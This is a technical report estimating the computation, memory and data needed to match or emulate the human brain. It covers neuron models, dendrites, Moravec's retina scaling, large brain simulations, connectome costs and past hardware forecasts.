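The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thought it more than sufficient for task performance and based his high-end figure on it. Izhikevich's model has only two equations but reproduces many of the firing patterns that biologists observe. The range for firing decisions is therefore again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

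Simple neuron models have had some success at predicting real spikes. In one review, they predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. But the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. Nobody can yet record all the signals that reach a neuron in a living animal, or fully test a model against them.

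Better brain recordings might not settle the question either. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and change everything. They found interesting structure in the data, but the methods did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

### Computation in dendrites

The simplest neuron models treat dendrites as wires that carry every input to the cell body. Real dendrites can respond disproportionately when several inputs arrive together, and they can produce spikes of their own. Carlsmith thought these effects were probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions.

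Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to the project, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation their nonlinear operations can add. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply a 10-FLOP nonlinear operation to the sum, and the cell body then adds the ten results and applies its own 10-FLOP operation, the total is 10 × 110 + 20 = 1,120 FLOPs, or 11% more. A dendritic tree cannot have more of these nonlinear operations than it has inputs, so the total can rise about elevenfold at most.

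The argument is weaker if synapses need computation only when a spike arrives but the model has to recompute every branch each millisecond. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, describes a model of a human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex in which about 25 dendritic spikes could occur independently and at the same time, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. At 10 FLOPs per branch per millisecond, 25 branches in each of 10^11 neurons would take 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is still within the range, though near the top, even when every neuron in the brain is assumed to be this complex.

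The table's figure of 2 × 10^21 comes from a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Accurate prediction required a seven-layer network that uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that let in more current when the surrounding membrane is already excited. When their currents were removed from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

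But the experiment shows only that a network of that size is enough, and a smaller one may do just as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) presents a model with components inspired by real neurons. With a few thousand parameters, the model accurately matched the spikes of a detailed model of the same type of cell, where the earlier approach had needed millions. If it has 5,000 parameters and uses each of them once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, it needs 10^7 FLOP/s, and 10^11 such neurons need 10^18 FLOP/s. Under these assumptions, the better-designed model cuts the estimate for the brain by a factor of about 2,000.

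Beniaguev and colleagues had also proposed testing their claim by teaching a real cortical neuron to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognise handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, another adviser to the project, was very sceptical that a single neuron could manage it. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) comes close to this test, but with a simulated neuron. The study used a deep network as a stand-in for a detailed model of a rat neuron to work out how to adjust the strength and position of each synapse. After this training, the simulated neuron classified images and sounds much better than simple neuron models did. It also solved ten-bit parity, which means telling whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. Performance fell markedly when the researchers collapsed the dendrites' structure or removed their nonlinear responses.

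*Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, an earlier study, got a more modest result from a detailed model of the same type of cell. The study trained the model with the rule for a perceptron, an artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The model did about as well as a perceptron, but the study used only excitatory synapses and a much simpler training method. The 2026 result suggests that a cortical neuron can do hard computations if its synapses are arranged well enough, but it is still unclear whether a living brain arranges them that way.

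A task that sounds hard may also need little computation. An ordinary network, for example, can compute ten-bit parity with only ten hidden units. The first switches on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on up to ten. An output unit then adds their signals with alternating plus and minus signs, which gives 1 for an odd number of "on" inputs and 0 for an even number. So the neuron's success at parity is no evidence that imitating it takes 10^7 FLOPs per millisecond.

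Until recently, the evidence for independent computation in dendrites came from cells and tissue outside the body. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* describes a July 2026 study in which Attila Losonczy's team recorded from parts of single neurons while mice explored virtual environments. In familiar places, the dendrites' activity mostly matched the cell body's. In a new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the cell body did. When the team moved a reward within a familiar place, some dendrites kept traces of the earlier activity after the cell body had adjusted. This is good evidence that a model of the cell body alone leaves something out, but it doesn't establish how many more FLOPs a model would need to include it.

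Human neurons may be more complex still. In a 2026 paper announced in Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, Aizenbud, Segev and colleagues linked the greater functional complexity of human cortical neurons to the shape of their dendrites and the nonlinear behaviour of their synapses. Segev calls a single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device" in Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons*. But the human neuron had less than twice as many simultaneous dendritic spikes as the rat neuron, which makes little difference to an estimate uncertain by factors of a thousand.

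The success of simple models is weaker evidence for simple neurons than it seems. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron with three inputs on each of two branches. Its probability of firing is 6%, plus 40 percentage points for each branch whose inputs are all active. A model that adds up the separate effects of all six inputs captures 55% of the information they carry about the output. With only a rough total for each branch, a simple model captures 96% of the information still available, and with only a single value at the cell body, it captures 100%. The fit improves because the rougher measurements discard 85% of the information, including almost everything a simple model would get wrong.

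A fair test therefore has to give the model the neuron's actual inputs at each synapse. The seven-layer network and its smaller successor were both tested this way, but only against a simulated cell. Given the dendrite results, 10^13 FLOP/s looks too low for a model that represents every neuron separately, and 10^16 to 10^18 looks more realistic. A system that does the brain's tasks in some other way could still need only 10^15 or less.

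### Learning, glia and slow chemical signals

So far the synapses' weights have been fixed. Brains can also learn new tasks, so B has to cover learning as well.

Most proposed learning rules require little computation. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse based on the activity of the two neurons it connects, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A model in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds might need 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single weight per synapse. Carlsmith concluded that 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike would probably cover learning, so learning would not push the total outside the range of 10^13 to 10^17.

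Slower changes in the brain, such as those involved in learning, should add little to the computation required. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, formed or disappeared over two weeks. Energy use also suggests this, since more than half of the energy in the outer layer of the brain goes to ordinary signalling, leaving less than half for learning and everything else.

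Learning would take much more computation if a model had to update each synapse continuously. At one FLOP per synapse per millisecond, it would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, suggested that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane. The brain has considerably more ion channels than synapses. Carlsmith counted learning among the biggest uncertainties in the mechanistic method, but he did not think ignorance of how the brain learns was itself a reason to expect a high number.

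Some glia, the brain's other main type of cell, process information as well as supporting and maintaining neurons. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions are not working, and then make it change its behaviour. The brain has only about one glial cell per neuron, not ten as scientists once believed, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Even if an average glial cell took as many FLOP/s to model as an average neuron, including glia would no more than double the total FLOP/s needed to model the brain.

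Neurons also release slower chemical signals, such as neuropeptides, which spread through the fluid between cells. These signals clearly affect behaviour, but they are infrequent and imprecise. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of neuropeptide. The packet acts on a whole population of cells, so a model can calculate its effect once for the population instead of separately at every synapse.

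That reasoning does not apply to electrical synapses, which pass current directly between two neurons in a fraction of a millisecond. A model might have to update them a thousand times a second, while an ordinary synapse needs about one update a second. Electrical synapses would then account for most of the computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones. Carlsmith left them out mainly because experts regard their role as minor, a weaker reason than he had for leaving out glia or neuropeptides.

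### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec asked how much computing a robot needs to do the same job as a group of neurons, which let him avoid the question of how neurons work. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is relatively clear and he had spent his career on robot vision.

About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Moravec took each of them to report an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection:

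1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, about one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which would explain why the two were closely matched.

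This check is weak because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If the brain were equivalent to a 10-billion-MIPS computer, the same match would imply an efficiency of one part in 3,000. It is hard to say why that would be less plausible, since the brain did not evolve to play chess.

The estimate of 100 instructions per detection is better supported. In his interview with Open Philanthropy, Pearlmutter thought that Moravec's estimates of the computation needed for robot vision were likely accurate, given Moravec's expertise. But the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, signal when something it predicted doesn't appear, and adapt to different light levels.

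Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is also uncertain. Moravec scaled by volume, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would reduce his estimate to 10^12 instructions per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, found ratios from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether he compared mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these ratios gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

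Using any of these ratios means assuming that the rest of the brain resembles the retina. But the retina is more specialised than most of the brain, learns less, and works under unusual physical constraints, such as having to fit inside the eye. Cortex might therefore need more computation per cubic millimetre than retina, or a different kind of computation.

Newer models of the retina give much higher figures. Deep neural networks trained to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the neurons whose axons leave the eye, outperform various other models on natural images. Simulating a million ganglion cells with these networks would take about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which would imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

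For each fibre leaving the eye, the neural networks use 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second. The gap is four or five orders of magnitude, partly because Moravec's program did less than a retina does. The rest may come from the networks' design, which nobody has shown to be necessary for the task. Carlsmith took the higher figures as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is too low.

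Comparing the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, with an image-recognition network gives lower estimates. The network EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. If the visual cortex did nothing else and contained 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, matching the whole brain would take only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s.

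Besides classifying images, the visual cortex contributes to movement, prediction and learning. People also recognise more categories than the network's 1,000 and make fewer strange mistakes. These figures would imply 10^15 only if image classification were between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the visual cortex's work. Carlsmith could not determine the true share, and treated this comparison as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

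Moravec (1998) estimated in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* that 10^14 instructions per second could replace the brain's 10^11 neurons. That gives each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he acknowledged was probably not enough to simulate it. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce the overall function of groups of about a thousand neurons. Findings about the complexity of single neurons therefore refute his estimate only if programs must copy that complexity to achieve the same results.

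### Bounds from energy and communication

The limit method is based on the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that this power allows at most 1.6 × 10^22 information-erasing operations per second.

That limit applies to the brain's own operations. Turning it into a limit on the FLOP/s of a computer that replaces the brain takes a further step, because a digital model can need far more operations to simulate a physical process than the process itself could be said to perform. Carlsmith did not consider the method conclusive, but he found related arguments persuasive and thought it unlikely that the required FLOP/s exceed the bounds it suggests.

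The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated how many signals cross the brain's connections each second and compared this with a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. In the few computers it examined, speed on the benchmark was roughly proportional to FLOP/s. If the same ratio of benchmark speed to FLOP/s holds for brains, a brain's performance is equivalent to between about 10^16 and a few times 10^17 FLOP/s.

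There is no strong reason to expect brains and computers to have the same ratio of computation to communication, since the amount of information going in and out of a system does not limit the computation inside it. Carlsmith gives the example of a 240-digit number, about 800 bits long, that took some 900 years of processor time to factor, even though the answer is also short. He had not checked the communication estimates and included them mostly to encourage further work.

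### A higher estimate from 2025

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate the brain's maximum computing speed at 1.72 × 10^18 or 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, depending on how they convert brain activity into FLOPs.

Ma and Guo simulated small groups of neurons arranged on the surface of a sphere, the layout they found to use the least energy. A group could settle into many different repeating patterns of activity, depending on the order and timing of the first spikes. They treated each pattern as a piece of stored information and proposed that the whole brain works by combining such groups. On this basis, they estimated that the brain can store up to 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, compared with an earlier maximum of 10^15 bytes that they cite.

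To get FLOP/s, the paper counts either the combined output of a spike, or the amount of memory the brain could operate on per unit of time, as several floating-point operations. The estimate is high mainly because of these conversions and because the proposed groups can hold so many patterns, not because anyone has observed the brain doing more work. According to the paper, its architecture is not well suited to floating-point operations and the brain needs a different measure. The paper also counts 64-bit operations, which use eight times as many bits per number as the 8-bit operations Carlsmith thought adequate.

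Ma and Guo support their figure with an energy calculation. They put the brain's theoretical minimum power for 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 2.37 watts, close to the 3 watts they say it uses for computing and communication. They conclude that the brain is 79% efficient and that their estimate is therefore reasonable. But a minimum below 3 watts shows only that the estimate is physically possible. The 79% figure also appears to conflict with a 1998 study by Laughlin and colleagues, which found that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum.

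### Sufficient, necessary and equivalent

It is easier to show that an amount of computation is enough, as Carlsmith tried to do, than to find the minimum. One working program proves that an amount is enough, but proving that a smaller amount is too little requires ruling out every possible program within that limit. The evidence therefore tends to give upper bounds, which a better-designed model can lower, as happened with the single cortical neuron.

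There are reasons to expect the true minimum to be below 10^13. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's activity, so a program may not have to represent them one by one. The brain also evolved under limits on volume and energy, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith found the arguments for a requirement below his range more compelling than the arguments for one above it.

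Counting a system's parts can also overstate how much it computes. Suppose a chip has 10^11 transistors and each can switch 10^9 times a second. Counting every possible switch as an operation would give 10^20 operations per second, though the chip might be rated at 10^15 FLOP/s. Estimates that count every spike at every synapse could overstate the brain's computation in the same way.

On the other hand, Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the minimum computation needed for the full range of human abilities cannot be far below the amount the brain performs.

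The brain has no single FLOP/s figure, because it does not perform floating-point operations and the conversion depends on the purpose. If the purpose is only to reproduce the brain's results, the relevant figure is the least computation that would produce them by any method, which nobody knows how to calculate. For an emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of individual molecules.

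Forecasters usually want to know a third quantity, the computation used by the first adequate program that people produce. That program could need more than 10^15 FLOP/s even if a far more efficient one is possible, because developers can only build what their training methods can find. Carlsmith did not try to estimate this quantity, which depends on AI developers' methods and resources as well as on the brain.

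## Memory, communication and the emulation of a real brain

The estimates of brain-equivalent computation include only arithmetic. A machine that represents each of the brain's connections individually must also store them and carry signals between them, which can take far more chips than the arithmetic does.

### Storing the connections

At one byte (eight bits) per weight for the low estimate of 10^14 synapses and two bytes for the high one of 10^15, the weights take up:

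10^14 synapses × 1 byte = 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes (TB)

10^15 synapses × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^15 bytes, or 2,000 TB

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra had 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory, the most of any single GPU in 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Storing the weights would take about 350 to 7,000 of these chips. By contrast, a single H100, an older chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain. A complete facility costs $50,000 or more per chip, so hardware that can hold the weights costs at least $17 million to $350 million.

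Disks are much cheaper. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* estimates that a brain stores 10 to 100 TB of information, which would have cost $300 to $3,000 to keep on disk in 2015. But a disk is too slow for a running model, which has to look up a synapse's weight whenever a spike arrives.

Besides the weights, the machine must store which neurons each synapse connects. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed eight bytes per synapse, but current software uses more. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its program could fit 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. JUPITER has 23,536 chips with 96 GB of fast memory each (*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, 2026), which comes to about 23 bytes per synapse.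 JUPITER runs at 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times Carlsmith's figure, but it could hold only the lowest estimate of the brain's synapses and about a fifth of its neurons.

Some programs save memory by generating connections from a statistical rule each time they need them. This works for a random network but would not work for a copy of a particular brain, because that brain's memories and skills depend on connections that no simple rule can regenerate.

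A system that only has to match the brain's task performance may need far fewer stored numbers than an emulation, just as it may need fewer FLOP/s. Many users can also share one stored copy of the system if its weights stay fixed. Emulations that learn from their own experiences would each need a separate copy.

### Moving the signals

A processor can compute only as fast as numbers reach it from memory. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the simulator used for the largest brain simulation so far, reports that each GPU read 10^12 bytes a second, or 5 × 10^11 two-byte weights. If each weight is used in one addition, the chip performs 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, however high its peak speed. If 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second, reading the weights would take 2,000 such chips.

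This gap between arithmetic and memory has been widening. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures for the past two decades in which peak arithmetic speed grew 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. A tenfold gain therefore took about 4 years for arithmetic, 10 for memory bandwidth and 14 for links. These figures measure speed rather than price, but they suggest that the doubling times in the cost formula are too short for a program that spends most of its time moving data.

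Simulations of spiking networks appear to be programs of this kind. Golosio and colleagues describe sending spikes between the nodes of a cluster as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. They ran a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 GPUs. Each area needed its own GPU because of memory limits, and the model ran about 15 times slower than real time.

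Engineers have two main ways to reduce the traffic. Event-driven programs skip the empty updates between spikes, which can cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though the advantage shrinks in dense, active networks. Other designs put memory and arithmetic in the same place. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reports on a Peking University chip that stores data and computes in a single memory array. The GPU was an A100, the generation before the H100, and the speed-up is a best case for one chip, which doesn't show how thousands of them would exchange spikes.

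### An estimate based on communication

The communication estimate from AI Impacts uses a supercomputer benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links a machine follows each second while it searches a huge random network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each synapse as a link and each spike that reaches it as one traversal:

1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

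The record at the time was 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside this range. At the 2015 price of 26 cents an hour per billion TEPS, matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Buying the hardware would have cost $200 million to $7 billion. The same machine provides both TEPS and FLOP/s, so their costs should not be added together.

The method is appealing because spikes are easier to count than computations. Its main assumption is that following a link in the benchmark is about as hard as delivering a spike. The benchmark's networks have about 32 links per node, whereas AI Impacts estimated that the brain has 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron. But the benchmark's random links are probably harder to follow than the brain's, many of which are local. The estimate also leaves out all communication inside neurons.

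AI Impacts expected the price to fall tenfold every four years and reach $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028. It inferred that rate from the relationship between TEPS and FLOP/s, not from a record of TEPS prices. At that rate, the price would now be about $8 to $300 an hour. If it had fallen only as fast as links between chips improved, it would still be about $740 to $27,000 an hour.

### How much biology to include

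The requirements for an emulation depend mainly on how much biological detail it has to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom defined eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. The consensus among the experts they polled at their 2007 workshop was that an emulation would need one of the three levels in this table.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory | FLOP/s | When $1 million would buy the FLOP/s | Chip cost at end-of-2025 prices |
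|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Each neuron's firing and the changing state of each synapse | 8,000 TB | 10^18 | 2019–2042 | $11 million |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 TB | 10^22 | 2033–2068 | $114 billion |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites, the small molecules of the cell's chemistry, in each compartment | 10^6 TB | 10^25 | 2044–2087 | $114 trillion |

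The last column multiplies the price of $11,400 per 10^15 FLOP/s, so it assumes 16-bit numbers and full utilisation and ignores memory.

The second level, for example, has 10^15 compartments that each take 1,000 FLOPs per step, at 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10^22 FLOP/s. The factors listed for the first level (10^15 synapses, 10 FLOPs and 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed total.

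The earlier dates come from extrapolating the price trend for supercomputers, and the later ones from the slower trend for ordinary computers. The earliest date proved too optimistic, because 10^18 FLOP/s still cost about 11 times the $1 million budget at the end of 2025. If computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years, the price would reach $1 million six to nine years later, in the early to mid-2030s.

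The memory forecast has proved less accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 8,000 TB by 2019, and regarded processing speed as a more serious problem than memory. Today $1 million pays for about 20 AI chips in a complete facility, which together have less than 6 TB of fast memory. Sandberg and Bostrom based their forecast on ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than the memory on AI chips but slower.

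Not all the workshop participants agreed with the consensus. Two expected simpler models to be enough, and two thought that at least the first emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes, which would take 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP/s. Experiments have not yet settled the question.

### Hardware for a fly, a mouse and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed to run two fairly simple models. One treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when their sum reaches a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five compartments governed by Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use.

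A fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, fits comfortably on one modern GPU in either model. Emulating a mouse's brain, with about 70 million neurons, is estimated to take around 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 TB of memory. One GPU is fast enough, but holding the data takes four to seven Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect a five-compartment model of the human brain to need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which the AI company xAI built with 100,000 H100s. The imbalance between arithmetic and memory is probably similar to the mouse's. At the mouse model's 300,000 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 1,300 to 2,600 TB. Between 26 and 340 H100s could do the arithmetic at peak speed, but the data would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultras. Because of imbalances like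 this, Zanichelli and colleagues rank memory and the links between chips ahead of raw processing as bottlenecks.

Neither model includes long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation based on either could not form new memories. Both also omit glia and the slower chemical signals between neurons. Some researchers think hundreds of compartments per neuron may be necessary, and the hardware requirements would grow in proportion.

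### The largest simulations

One simulation has already reached the human brain's number of neurons. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs with 16 GB of memory each. Memory determined how many neurons each GPU could hold. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second.

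At the lower firing rate, the whole cluster processed about 5 × 10^12 spikes at synapses per second of computing time. Even at Carlsmith's generous estimate of 100 FLOPs per spike, that is 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or half the peak speed of one H100. The simulator also did other work, such as updating each neuron every millisecond, but arithmetic can hardly explain why thousands of GPUs ran so slowly. Lu and colleagues attribute the slowness to memory access and sending spikes between GPUs.

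They also had to simplify the brain considerably. Neurons in the cortex had an average of 1,000 incoming synapses, although real ones can have 10,000. Neurons in the cerebellum, which make up 80% of the total, had only 100. Signals arrived without the delays of real nerve fibres, and the synapses did not learn. The GPUs had less than five bytes of memory per synapse, and Golosio and colleagues note that the program does not store individual synapses.

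The model's wiring came from brain scans of one of the researchers. These scans show how strongly small regions are connected, but not which neurons connect to each other or which direction signals travel. Lu and colleagues then adjusted the strength of the synapses until the model reproduced the same person's functional MRI signals, which measure blood oxygen. The average correlation between the model's signals and the real ones was 0.93 at rest. When the person rated pictures, it was 0.53 across the brain.

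Those results are weak evidence that the model emulates a real brain. The researchers had fitted the model to the signals it was supposed to match, and a network of only 200 million neurons, with 100 synapses each, produced very similar signals. Because the test can hardly distinguish 200 million neurons from 86 billion, it provides little evidence about whether the individual neurons are modelled correctly.

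A November 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex has far fewer neurons but models each in more detail. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan, a partner in the project, reports almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions. The Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how the model tracks ion flows and voltages through many compartments of each neuron. The simulation ran about 32 times slower than real time on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). GeekWire puts Fugaku's speed at over 4 × 10^17 operations a second.

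If computation scales with neuron count, simulating a human brain in that much detail in real time would take about 10^23 operations a second. This estimate assumes the simulation used all of Fugaku at full speed, so the true requirement could be much lower. It is still within about a factor of ten of the 10^22 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for the electrophysiology level in 2008.

### A fly with a wiring diagram

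The fruit fly is a better test of whether computing is the main obstacle, because one GPU can run its brain and researchers have mapped its wiring synapse by synapse. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a simulated body to a model of the fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company claims this is a complete brain emulation, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

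The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. In it, the team explains that a handful of neurons steer the body through controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate a walking fly. The team chose by hand how strongly those neurons affect the movements. The visual system runs, but its activity is "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the model cannot respond differently to food when it is full.

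More FLOP/s would not supply any of this. Eon Systems suggests recording more real neurons to find out how their firing translates into movement, and expects that reproducing a broad range of behaviour from the wiring will take more data on how the neurons function.

### The missing human data

Researchers don't yet have even a wiring diagram of the human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest sample imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Software found around 16,000 cells in it, and the original release included 104 that people had checked and corrected. Checking and correcting each cell took an expert more than three and a half hours. At that pace, doing the same for 86 billion neurons would take 150 million people a year of full-time work.

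Automation is quickly reducing the cost of reconstructing a neuron, which fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Newer AI methods also make far fewer tracing errors. But at $100 each, reconstructing all the neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

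Cheaper computing can help with the tracing, but the tissue still has to be imaged. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 electron microscopes would need a decade to scan one human brain. They price each microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million, so the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion. The images would fill at least 2 × 10^21 bytes, a million times as much as the synapse weights at two bytes each, although compression could shrink the images by a factor of up to 128. Imaging with X-rays, or with light microscopes after chemically expanding the tissue, may eventually be cheaper, but neither method has been practical at this scale.

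A complete map would also have to show what each connection does. One study found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, so scans could supply some of the missing values. Researchers could check such predictions in living human brains only on small samples, because current methods record at most hundreds of neurons at a time, and methods still in development record a few thousand. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible. They propose learning the rules that link structure to function in worms, fish and flies, and then applying those rules to mammals.

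Cheap arithmetic alone therefore cannot make human emulation feasible. Collecting data is the slow part, and its cost does not follow the price of chips. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new project to model the human brain, for which scientists plan to spend five years gathering training data. Such a model might be a simulation and not an emulation, however well it predicted brain activity.

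## Forecasts of a $1,000 brain and a one-cent brain

Moravec and Kurzweil each chose a processing speed for the brain and a price they considered cheap, then extended the trend in computing prices to find when a machine of that speed would cost that little. This method did not require brain scans. Most of the dates they forecast have passed or are close enough to check against chip prices.

### Moravec's forecasts

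In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he first estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^12 operations per second, by comparing the number of switching events in the brain with switching in computer circuits. AI researchers then had computers that ran at 10^6 operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of Apollo could wire together a million of Intel's new microprocessors in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he had given up on that idea and expected a supercomputer to reach the required power in about 20 years. This forecast was about right, since the best supercomputers of 1998 could do a trillion calculations per second. At the end of 2025, chips with 10^12 FLOP/s at 16 bits cost about $11.

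In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec raised the estimate to 10^13 operations per second by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. He forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. (He later remembered the personal computer's price as $10,000, both in his 2004 history and in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*.) Both forecasts came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintoshes for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. By 2023 AMD's RX 7600, the $270 graphics card on the extended Kurzweil chart, had a peak speed of twice 10^13.

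By 1998 Moravec was scaling by volume, which gave an estimate for the brain of 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. He expected the hardware for humanlike robots to appear in the 2020s and home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. In the preface to his book of the same year, he allowed forty years, until 2038, for a thousand-dollar computer to reach humanlike competence.

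The 1999 version of Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* forecast another 30 or 40 years, which pointed to 2029–2039. Scientific American's 2008 update of that text gave 20 or 30 years, or 2028–2038, so he had hardly moved the date in nine years. Grace cites the 2008 version when she writes that by 2009 he had lengthened his forecast to another 20 or 30 years, but he had already moved to a later date between the 1998 paper and the 1999 article.

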